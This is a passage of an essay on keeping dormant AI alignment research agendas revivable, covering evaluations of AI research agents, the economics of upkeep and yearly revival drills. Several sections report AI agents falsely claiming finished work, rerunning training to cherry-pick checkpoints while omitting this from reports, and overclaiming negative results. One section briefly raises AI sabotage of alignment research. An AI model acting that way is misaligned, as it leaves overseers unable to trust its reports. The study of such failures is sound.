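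| Resources | No time limit, and up to eight powerful graphics chips | Six days, $3,000 for using the model, and graphics chips | 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time per model |
| Who judged the work | An AI judge, using the scientists' conditions | The original papers' authors | Epoch AI's researchers, by comparing performance |
| Result | None of 135 submissions met every condition | The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 | The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain |

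### Carrying out somebody else's plan

The test by Lee and colleagues most closely resembles reviving an agenda from unusually good records. Someone who knew the work chose the direction, and the agents could see all the conditions in advance. The agents could also search the internet, and the researchers restarted them up to five times if they stopped early. Missing information therefore doesn't explain most of the failures.

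A more common cause was that agents checked their own work badly. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found this in 58. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then checked its progress against the schedule instead of the plan and reported that all 41 runs were complete.

The result of zero in 135 makes the agents look worse than they were, because a submission failed if it missed a single item on a long checklist. Of the submissions, 128 lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan dated before the experiments, while only 83 missed the scientific targets the scientists had set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting about 84% of the items on the scientists' lists. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its score may be too high.

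Giving the agents more time might not have helped. When Lee and colleagues compared attempts by the same agent, the longer ones scored no better.

Epoch AI's test suggests that having the right idea is not enough either. Fable 5 didn't match the human paper's result even when Epoch's researchers gave it the text. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in training, rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model, but also fell short. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. A group that preserves only its papers could leave its successors with the same difficulty, which is another reason to save the original code.

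### Choosing what to try

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had to decide for themselves how to answer the question. They handled all of the engineering, including literature reviews, broken GPU environments and hundreds of experiments, although most of the researchers' collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The original authors noticed that the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

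The agents then gave up on those ideas too soon. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It had intended to compare three methods, saw some basic positive results from the first, and ignored the others. The second agent was trying to detect when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model expects. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

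If an agent runs one small experiment and reports that a dormant agenda's main idea doesn't work, the report could be especially damaging, because there may be nobody left who knows that the experiment was too weak. The caretaker might even add the idea to the list of failed attempts, and newcomers would then avoid it. An agent's negative results should therefore include the smallest effect that the experiment could have detected.

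The test was harder than a revival should be because the agents had no notes from the original authors. A good record of past attempts might have stopped them from abandoning promising ideas. The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. But repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding tools produced nearly all the same failures.

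One finding about emergent misalignment did interest the reviewers. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on harmful answers to a narrow set of questions makes it behave badly in many other situations. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this broad effect. A newcomer may not recognize a useful lead like this in a paper that deserves rejection, though an expert might.

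### Whether the reports were accurate

An AI system that admits it failed is easier to deal with than one that falsely claims success. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both exaggerated what they had achieved. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but only 15% after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

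Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs. Because scores vary by chance, picking the best run makes even a useless method look better. If a method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5 wrote in its log that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left its own reruns out of its report.

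Lee and colleagues found false or unsupported claims more often. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check, and 68 claimed that the agent had completed work it hadn't done. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and those agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. The difference may come from the tasks, since Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a score and the others were writing a paper. Newcomers can't assume that an agent will behave in either way, so they will have to check the logs as well as the final report.

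### How quickly the evidence could go out of date

People deciding whether to preserve an agenda need to know what AI systems will be able to do when someone wants to revive it, possibly years later. In the study by Lee and colleagues, newer models did much better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the integrity check on none of its 15 projects, Opus 5.5 on four, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, and GPT-6 Astra on 11. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also report fast progress in skills useful for AI research, and say this progress is getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

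Even so, the best public models have clear weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

Faster engineering also shortens a revival only to the extent that engineering is what takes the time. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, point out that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose a restart would take people ten months, six for engineering and four for deciding what to try and whether it worked. If AI makes the engineering a hundred times faster, it takes about two days, but the restart still takes just over four months. Kapoor and Narayanan are well known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced their research.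 The arithmetic is sound, though future AI systems may also shorten the other four months of work.

### Why some alignment research is hard to judge

Even if AI systems become as good at alignment research as the best people, somebody will still have to recognise their good work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The first aims to raise a number, such as a test score. The second, which includes most science, has no single number to raise, but experiments and mathematical checks settle many disagreements. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith considers humanity's record of evaluating conceptual research fairly weak, because experts disagree for so long.

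Alignment research includes all three kinds of work. Weak-to-strong training has a score, interpretability has experiments, and deciding whether the concept of an agent used in a theorem fits real AI systems is conceptual work. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about automating the parts of alignment that people can check with experiments or formal methods.

Conceptual research can also become empirical. Carlsmith counts the original 2018 proposal for debate as conceptual because nobody could test it properly at the time, but better models have since made experiments possible. A conceptual agenda might become testable while dormant, so a group shouldn't discard one just because nobody can evaluate it now.

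Researchers who judge a colleague's work also know something about how that colleague works, and can usually assume that the colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer. They have less evidence of this for an AI system, so they have to rely more on the finished work. Carlsmith takes seriously the argument that people must be able to recognise a solution to alignment if they could ever have found one by themselves, but sees this difference as a gap in it. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so "as good as the top experts" depends on whose opinion counts. A small dormant agenda may have only a few relevant experts, who may have moved to other jobs.

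AI systems could help with judging too. They could divide a long argument into smaller claims, or debate its weak points in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that this can fully replace expertise. A large team of untrained workers probably couldn't evaluate new string theory research, however well they divided up the task. But he expects companies to work hard on these methods, because they need to evaluate AI's work in many other fields.

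He also considers whether an AI system might secretly sabotage alignment research to pursue its own goals. This would be a particular danger for the agendas discussed here. Christiano expects people to need an approach like ARC's if existing alignment methods break down, and they would then have little reason to trust an AI system's research. They could still use a proof checked by an independent program, or an experiment they could repeat themselves. Relying on a persuasive essay about the nature of agency would be much riskier.

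### Whether judging is easier than producing

Recognising good research may still be much easier than doing it. If so, AI systems could revive an agenda by producing many attempts at the research, and a few people or other AI systems could choose between them.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues gives this idea some support. The agents could ask a separate AI reviewer to assess their papers, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the criticisms that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, when they should have changed their experiments. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that was more lenient than the rest.

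But both papers were bad, so this study doesn't test whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one. The reviewer also listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, which made it hard for the agents to see what mattered. The human authors were better at saying which problems ruined the work.

Judging can be quick when experts have prepared for it. The agents tested by Lee and colleagues took about 1,943 hours to produce their submissions, and the AI judge assessed them in 63 hours, about 3% of that time. The scientists had already said what a successful project would need to show. An AI system drafted detailed checklists from their answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits to the material for all 15 projects. A group about to close could prepare similar checklists for its open problems.

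Without that preparation, human judges could soon become the bottleneck. If each review took a day, an expert would need more than six months of full-time work to review 135 papers. An expert on call for 40 hours a year could review five papers in that time.

### Keeping judges and graded examples

Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback, and that both can be crucial to automating research. An agenda with three researchers has even fewer of both. If it ends, software companies will keep improving AI systems that write code, but they are unlikely to collect feedback from those three researchers. The agenda's supporters should therefore make sure that at least one person who can judge the work remains available.

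They can also save some of that person's judgement as graded examples. The group could collect 20 short pieces of work, half sound and half seriously flawed, and write down what is right or wrong with each. Abandoned drafts and failed proofs would be useful. So would current AI agents' attempts at the agenda's open problems, because they contain the kinds of mistakes a future judge will need to catch. If each piece takes an expert two hours, at $100 an hour, the collection would cost $4,000.

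Newcomers could then test an AI reviewer's judgment, or their own, before relying on it to assess new work. A reviewer that rejects everything would get 10 of the 20 right. One that guesses at random has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. The group should keep the answers offline with the caretaker, since a future model might otherwise learn them in training, as GPT-6 Astra probably did with the paper in Epoch AI's test.

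Good results on these examples wouldn't prove that a reviewer could judge a completely new idea. The examples would also preserve the group's mistakes, including any bias towards its own approach. It would help to have an outside critic grade some of them and to record where the critic and the group disagree.

While the original researchers are still available, they can also test the whole plan by running a revival test with an AI agent as the newcomer. They could remove a recent unpublished result from a copy of their records, ask the agent to answer the same question from what is left, and grade the answer themselves, as the original researchers did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The test would show what the records lack while someone could still add it. It would take a few days of the researchers' time and, at that study's budget, cost up to $3,000 for the model, plus any computing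 for experiments.

### What it cost one organisation to prepare

Some people have tried to prepare for automated alignment research by building general tools. Coordinal Research, a startup that grew out of a fellowship in 2024, wanted researchers to be able to request an experiment, such as repeating a published result with one change, in ordinary language. Its system would set up a computer, write the code, run the experiment and return a report. Such a tool would suit people trying to revive an agenda from its files.

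Coordinal raised $125,000, less than it needed. More than half of a budget that size would go to computing and contractors, and the rest would cover two San Francisco area salaries for at most six months. The founder worked largely unpaid, at times spending about $5,000 a month of personal savings, and estimated that the same labour would have cost close to $1 million a year at industry rates.

In a last effort in early 2026, Coordinal spent about $30,000 on computing to improve its system's results on RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems. The system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, on a scale where 1 matches the benchmark's reference solution. But a friend who tried the version for ordinary users couldn't work out how to use it. The funder Coefficient Giving later turned down a request for $1 million, citing a lack of research experience, and Coordinal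 shut down most of its work.

By then, Anthropic's Claude Code had replaced an early version of Coordinal's system and later added features like those of another Coordinal tool. Newer models had also matched or beaten Coordinal's benchmark scores. A small group that wants to make its agenda easier for AI systems to revive should therefore leave general tools to the large companies and spend its money on checklists and graded examples that nobody else will make.

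Coordinal's founder also came to think that a grant too small for its purpose can do harm, because it keeps people trying without giving them enough money to succeed. Anyone who accepts $20,000 to automate an entire agenda runs this risk, but $4,000 is enough to finish a set of graded examples.

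## What a credible minimum contains and when it is worth paying for

A funder can also spend too much on preserving an agenda that nobody will ever want to revive. A sensible spending limit depends on how likely people are to want the agenda back, how much the upkeep would save them, and how likely the upkeep is to work when they need it.

### The break-even upkeep

Let λ be the chance in any year that someone wants to restart the agenda. Let S be what they would save, in money and delay, by starting with a kept core instead of only an archive. The core is whatever the upkeep pays for, such as a caretaker and working code. Let p be the chance that the core works when they call on it. If the core costs m a year, it is worth paying for when

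m < λ × p × S.

The right-hand side is the expected saving from one year of upkeep. The same rule holds if the funder plans to pay every year until someone wants the agenda. Let r be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the funder counts later money for less, and let V be the value today of keeping the core. Each year V should earn a return of rV. The funder gets this return from the chance λ of exchanging V for a saving worth pS, minus the upkeep:

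rV = λ(pS − V) − m, so V = (λpS − m) / (λ + r).

The discount rate appears only in the denominator, so it affects the size of V but not its sign. Upkeep and expected savings continue for the same uncertain length of time, so discounting shrinks both by the same proportion.

Suppose a core would save a team of four people a year of work. At Abram Demski's budget of $144,000 each, that work is worth $576,000. If the funder would also pay $200,000 for each month by which results come sooner, the twelve months are worth another $2.4 million, so S is about $3 million. With λ at 5%, the break-even upkeep is $150,000 a year if the core is certain to work (p = 1) and $45,000 a year if p is only 0.3.

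Three million dollars is a lot for one agenda, given that a call for proposals that Arb Research lists offered $40 million across 21 research areas, or about $1.9 million for each. Most of S in the example also comes from the value the funder puts on time. If the funder valued each month at $20,000, S would be $816,000, and the break-even upkeep at p = 0.3 would drop to about $12,000. A funder who isn't in a hurry has little reason to pay for more than good records.

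λ is even harder to estimate. Paul Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down. Spread over five years, the middle of that range is a little over 5% a year. But people whose methods had failed might turn to some other agenda. If there is a one in three chance that they would want this one, λ is about 2% a year, and the break-even upkeep at p = 0.3 and S = $3 million is $18,000 a year.

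### Not knowing which agendas people will want

Funders may object that they can't tell which agendas will matter. Studies of "sleeping beauties", papers that attract intense attention after years of neglect, support this objection. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) write in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* that current models of how citations accumulate can't predict delayed recognition. The most extreme cases became important outside the disciplines where they first appeared, so even experts in the original field might not have predicted their importance.

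This is a good argument against betting everything on one agenda, but the break-even rule requires only an average λ. Suppose a funder expects people to want one of ten dormant agendas back in the next ten years but has no idea which. Then λ is about 1% a year for each agenda, and with the same p and S the limit is $9,000 a year. That would pay for an archive and an expert on call, but not for a caretaker one day a week. If the funder could rule out five of the ten, the limit for each of the others would double to $18,000. A rough judgement about which agendas are hopeless is therefore useful even if nobody can predict which one people will want back.

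Most forgotten work stays forgotten. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* reports that bibliometrics researcher van Raan classed only about 0.01% of published papers as sleeping beauties. That figure isn't an estimate of λ, because his cut-offs were somewhat arbitrary and most papers never belonged to an agenda that anyone would pay to keep. Ke and colleagues later examined more than 22 million papers and found a continuous range from mild to extreme cases, so delayed recognition is more common than the 0.01% suggests. Even so, a funder who puts λ at 5% should have a specific reason, such as a named method whose failure would make people want the agenda.

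### When the chance or the saving changes over time

The simple rule assumes that λ, p and S stay the same. An archive usually gets worse, though, as its software rots and its papers fall behind the field. A core that keeps up then saves more each year. If the saving starts at S₀ and grows by g a year, the condition becomes

m < λp(S₀ + g / (λ + r)).

With λ and r both at 5%, a saving that starts at $1 million and grows by $200,000 a year justifies the same upkeep as a constant $3 million. Much of the benefit comes late, so a higher discount rate reduces the equivalent constant saving, to $2 million at r = 15%. The saving also can't grow forever, since a core never saves more than the cost and delay of redoing the research.

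Better AI systems move S in the opposite direction by making the archive more useful on its own. A funder who expects this can apply the simple rule each year and stop paying when the expected saving no longer covers the upkeep.

The need may also be concentrated in the next few years. If λ is 20% for three years and 1% afterwards, the limit at p = 0.3 is $180,000 a year for the first three years and $9,000 a year after that. It would make sense to pay for researchers for three years and then keep only the files. If the funder knows that someone will need the agenda in exactly two years, λ doesn't apply, and the two years of upkeep should together cost less than pS, or $900,000.

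Interest in a dormant agenda may fade instead. Van Raan's *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that a paper with hardly any citations rapidly becomes less likely to start attracting them the longer it stays dormant. The length of dormancy matters less for papers that were cited slightly more during it. If λ starts at 5% and halves each time the dormancy doubles, then at p = 0.3 the limit is $45,000 in the first year, $22,500 in the second and $11,250 in the fourth. A caretaker costing $18,000 would therefore be worth paying for about two and a half years.

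Alignment may not follow this pattern, because people could want an old agenda when newer methods fail, however long that takes. According to Scientific American's *Some of the Best Science Can Slumber for Years*, neglected papers tended to be rediscovered when scientists from other disciplines looked for new ideas, or when it became possible to test theories that were once untestable. Either event should lead a funder to raise λ. A caretaker could check for both once a year by looking at who cites the agenda and which of its untested claims can be tested with current models.

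### What the economics of mothballing adds

Economists have studied the same choice for mines, factories and ships, which an owner can operate, mothball or scrap. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck (1994) model a project's revenue as varying randomly and calculate the project's value in each state. The owner should reactivate a mothballed project when revenue reaches the level where the mothballed project is worth as much as a working one minus the cost of reactivation. At that level, the two values must also change at the same rate as revenue changes, since otherwise the owner would gain by acting slightly sooner or later.

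In *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, Martin and Brandão apply the model to drillships, about half of which were idle in late 2018. A new ship costs $346.5 million. A mothballed ship costs $5.475 million a year to maintain and $60 million to reactivate. A working ship costs about $125,000 a day to run, yet they calculate that its owner should keep it working until revenue drops to about $69,000 a day. Once the ship is idle, the owner should reactivate it if available revenue rises to about $203,000 a day and scrap it if that revenue drops to about $61,000 a day.

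Between $69,000 and $203,000, the right decision depends on whether the ship is already working, because starting and stopping cost money and conditions may soon reverse. A research funder faces similar costs, because researchers who leave are hard to rehire and newcomers take months to train. It would therefore be a mistake to close an active agenda after one disappointing year or to restart a dormant one after one encouraging paper.

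Martin and Brandão also find that mothballing makes sense only while the future is uncertain enough, with volatility above roughly 30% a year. Likewise, there is no point in paying to keep an agenda dormant if everyone is confident that it is useless, or that it is necessary. Scrapping also becomes better than mothballing if upkeep exceeds about $7 million, only 28% more than they assumed, or if reactivation costs more than about $85 million. A funder should therefore estimate the cost of the restart as well as the upkeep, because low upkeep does not justify keeping an agenda dormant if reviving it would still cost nearly as much as starting again.

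The break-even rule is a simpler version of this theory, in which demand is zero until it suddenly arrives. That probably suits alignment better than revenue that drifts up and down. Neither version settles how patient a research funder should be. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, modelled a research project with unpredictable results and found that a firm may do best to abandon it quickly as its prospects decline, sometimes while its expected profit is still positive. Guerra, Kort and colleagues (2018), in *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit*, describe a firm whose revenue is just above the level at which it should close for good. The firm may exit if revenue falls and mothball if it rises. Similarly, slightly better prospects could be a reason for an alignment group close to shutting down to choose upkeep over closure, but not yet to resume the research.

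### Three packages

The yearly budgets below are rough estimates for an agenda with about three former researchers. They assume that the caretaker is paid at the rate of the 2024 TransformerLens stipend, that occasional expert help costs $100 an hour, and that researchers cost the amount in Demski's budget.

| Yearly cost | Archive only | Archive with a caretaker | Small active core |
|---|---|---|---|
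| Storage and a web address | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Check of files and links, seven hours | $700 | – | – |
| Caretaker, one day a week | – | $18,000 | – |
| Expert on call, 30 hours | – | $3,000 | – |
| Researcher, half-time | – | – | $72,000 |
| Second trained researcher, quarter-time | – | – | $36,000 |
| Computing and AI subscriptions | – | $700 | $2,700 |
| Travel to meet other researchers | – | – | $3,000 |
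| Revival drill | – | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,000** | **$33,000** | **$125,000** |

All three packages start with the same handover, done before the group breaks up. It would cost about $24,500: $11,100 for four weeks of writing, $6,600 for 12 working days on the problem list, $2,800 for a week of packing code, data and expected results, and $4,000 for a set of graded examples. The savings needed to justify it are low for any agenda somebody might plausibly want again. At λ = r = 5%, the one-off cost and the $1,000 a year are worth paying if the archive would save its eventual users at least about $69,000, or just under six months of one researcher's time.

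An archive keeps the results, tools, data and open problems as they stood when the group closed. It keeps research judgement only where someone wrote it down, and it doesn't keep the people or their contacts. A caretaker keeps the tools running and the problem list current, and can answer newcomers' questions. An expert on call preserves some research judgement for as long as they remember it, and can introduce newcomers to a few former colleagues.

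The small active core keeps all five parts. The half-time researcher still chooses problems, tries them and talks to others in the field. The second person, who works quarter-time, spends much of that time learning the first researcher's reasoning and checking their work, so that one resignation doesn't end the agenda.

For most agendas, the caretaker package is probably the minimum that a funder could credibly call upkeep. Some archives might be enough alone, especially in mathematics, but a funder shouldn't assume this until newcomers have tried to use one.

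### Choosing between the packages

A funder should judge each package by what it adds to the next cheaper one. Suppose S is $3 million, and the caretaker package has a 30% chance of delivering that saving and the core an 80% chance. Both probabilities are guesses. The caretaker package costs $32,000 a year more than the archive, so it is worth funding if λ is above about 3.6%. The core costs another $92,000 a year and adds 50 percentage points to p, so the upgrade is worth funding only if λ is above about 6.1%.

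At λ = 5%, the caretaker is the best choice. But the core's two researchers may also produce useful results in the meantime, and if the funder values that research at more than $17,000 a year, the core is better. That is little for three-quarters of a researcher's time, so the decision could easily depend on whether the research is any good.

It also exposes the core's main danger: a small grant can keep an able researcher on weak work. Good researchers have alternatives. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts technical AI safety at about 600 FTEs in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. If the half-time researcher could otherwise do work worth $150,000 to the same funder for the same $72,000, the core has a hidden cost of $78,000 a year. Adding this to the budget raises the λ needed to justify the core from 6.1% to about 11.3%, before counting the value of any new results.

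The funder can reduce what the researcher gives up, but not eliminate it. A two-year grant with a fixed end date makes it easier for the researcher to leave. The researcher's other job could use the same skills, for example on a neighbouring agenda with more support. Before renewing the grant, the funder should also ask what the researcher would do without it. If that would be clearly better, the researcher should do it instead and remain an expert on call. A caretaker working one day a week gives up much less, which is another reason to prefer that package when λ is uncertain.

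### Mathematical, experimental and conceptual agendas

The same $33,000 should buy different things for different kinds of work.

| | Mathematical | Experimental | Conceptual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caretaker | $9,000 (half a day a week) | $18,000 (one day a week) | $4,500 (a quarter of a day a week) |
| Experts on call | $8,000 (80 hours) | $2,000 (20 hours) | $14,000 (140 hours) |
| Storage and computing | $1,000 | $4,000 | $500 |
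| Revival drill | $15,000 | $9,000 | $14,000 |

A mathematical agenda has little software to repair, so more of the money should be spent on conversations with people who know which problems to work on. The drill costs more because newcomers need about six weeks to learn the background and attempt a problem.

The caretaker of an experimental agenda spends most of their time on code. Once a year the caretaker should rerun the main experiment on a newer model, which is why the computing budget is larger. If the effect disappears in newer models, the agenda may no longer be needed. As AI agents get better at repairs, the caretaker could work fewer hours, which would leave more money for new experiments.

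A conceptual agenda, such as an attempt to say what it means for an AI system to be honest, has almost nothing for a caretaker to maintain. The 140 expert hours are best split between two people who disagree about the agenda, because one expert alone might preserve a set of opinions without the objections to them. The two could meet every few weeks to argue about a new paper or a newcomer's draft, and keep a dated record of where each has changed position. The drill has no answer key, so several people have to grade it, and it costs more than its length would suggest. Even with this money, p may be low, so a funder who wants to keep a conceptual agenda revivable may have to pay for the core.

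### A yearly revival drill

False assurance is a serious risk of any cheap plan. *A Dynamic Model of Cleanup* (2013) describes a similar problem in oil and gas production. Owners must pay to clean up a site when they close it permanently, so they have a reason to call a closure temporary even if they never intend to reopen. The study estimated how likely reactivation was and concluded that owners widely use temporary closure to avoid cleanup costs. A funder who pays for a website and a caretaker's title could likewise avoid admitting that an agenda is over, and others who might have rescued it would believe it was safe.

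A yearly drill is the best protection against this. The drill is a shorter version of the revival test, in which two newcomers who know a neighbouring field but have never worked on the agenda spend four weeks on it full-time. They may use any available AI agents. At $25 an hour, the rate Dovetail paid its first fellows, their pay comes to $8,000. Another $2,000 covers AI and computing, and $1,000 pays the on-call expert to act as examiner.

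As in the full test, the newcomers may question the caretaker but not the founder. The caretaker logs every question. If the agenda has an active core, the lead researcher stays out of the drill and the second researcher answers the questions, which also shows whether that person could take over.

| Task | Time | Pass mark | If the newcomers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a result that the examiner draws at random from a list of ten | One week | The result is within the recorded range, and the control comes out as expected | The caretaker repairs the materials within a month, and someone else tries a different result |
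| Explain a dead end that the archive leaves out | One week | They find the real reason, or one the examiner thinks equally good, and correctly predict what happens in a changed version | The expert on call explains the missing background in writing while still able to remember it |
| Extend the work to a new case | Two weeks | The result is correct, and the examiner would recommend paying for another month | The funder stops calling the agenda revivable, then either pays for a core or keeps only the archive |

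The examiner draws the first task at random so that a caretaker can't pass by maintaining only one demonstration. For the second task, the original team should leave about five unpublished dead ends with the examiner, because each can be used only once. The newcomers can pass the third task with a well-run experiment that finds no effect, provided they state the smallest effect it could have detected.

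Newcomers can also pass all three tasks by asking the caretaker for everything. If they ask more than about 20 questions, or if newcomers in two different years ask the same question, the answers belong in the written materials. An agenda that passes only because of the caretaker's answers may still be revivable, but losing the caretaker would end it.

Four weeks is short, because in Dovetail's experience people need about three months to get up to speed. The extension should therefore be self-contained, and passing the drill is weaker evidence that the agenda can be revived than passing a full revival test. A three-month test with the same two people would cost $26,000 in pay. It would be worth running once before the group closes and again before anyone spends a large sum on a restart.

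Drill results also let the funder estimate p better than by guessing. With no prior information, a standard estimate is (passes + 1) / (drills + 2), which gives 0.25 after two failures and no passes, and 0.2 after three. With λ at 5% and S at $3 million, the expected saving is $37,500 a year after two failures and $30,000 after three. The caretaker package costs $32,000 more than the archive, so it stops being worth paying for after three failures in a row. The formula treats every drill alike, but repairs after the first failure should improve the chances in the second. If the second drill fails anyway, that is stronger evidence that the materials are beyond repair.

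The funder should publish each result, including the failures, on the page where people would look for the agenda, so that anyone who wants to save it knows how much time they have.

### When to stop paying

A funder should decide on the conditions for stopping before the first payment, because a caretaker who depends on the money will always be able to think of a reason to continue. Any of these would be a good reason to end upkeep:

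- The expected saving has been below the upkeep for two years in a row, on estimates of λ, p and S that the funder wrote down each year. Waiting for a second year guards against dismissing people who would be hard to replace because of one pessimistic guess.
- Newcomers have failed three drills in a row.
- Another group has started producing new results on the agenda. The caretaker should give that group the materials and the remaining money.
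- Newcomers with only the archive and AI agents do as well in a drill as newcomers who also have the caretaker. S is then close to zero.
- A proof or experiment has refuted an assumption the agenda can't do without.
- In three years, nobody outside the project has used the materials, cited the work or asked a question, and the event that was supposed to create demand looks no closer.

A sleeping beauty would also meet the last condition. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Nature (2015) that he would expect a paper with no citations after ten years to remain uncited. Waiting ten years would cost $330,000 with a caretaker but $10,000 with an archive. So three years of silence is enough reason to let the caretaker go, but not to delete anything.

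The funder should give at least three months' notice and tell other funders, who may estimate λ to be higher. The caretaker can use that time to update the archive, record the drill results and add the log of questions and answers. Even the remaining $1,000 a year is optional, because the caretaker could deposit the code with Software Heritage and the papers and data in a free public repository, with a note on each explaining when and why upkeep ended.
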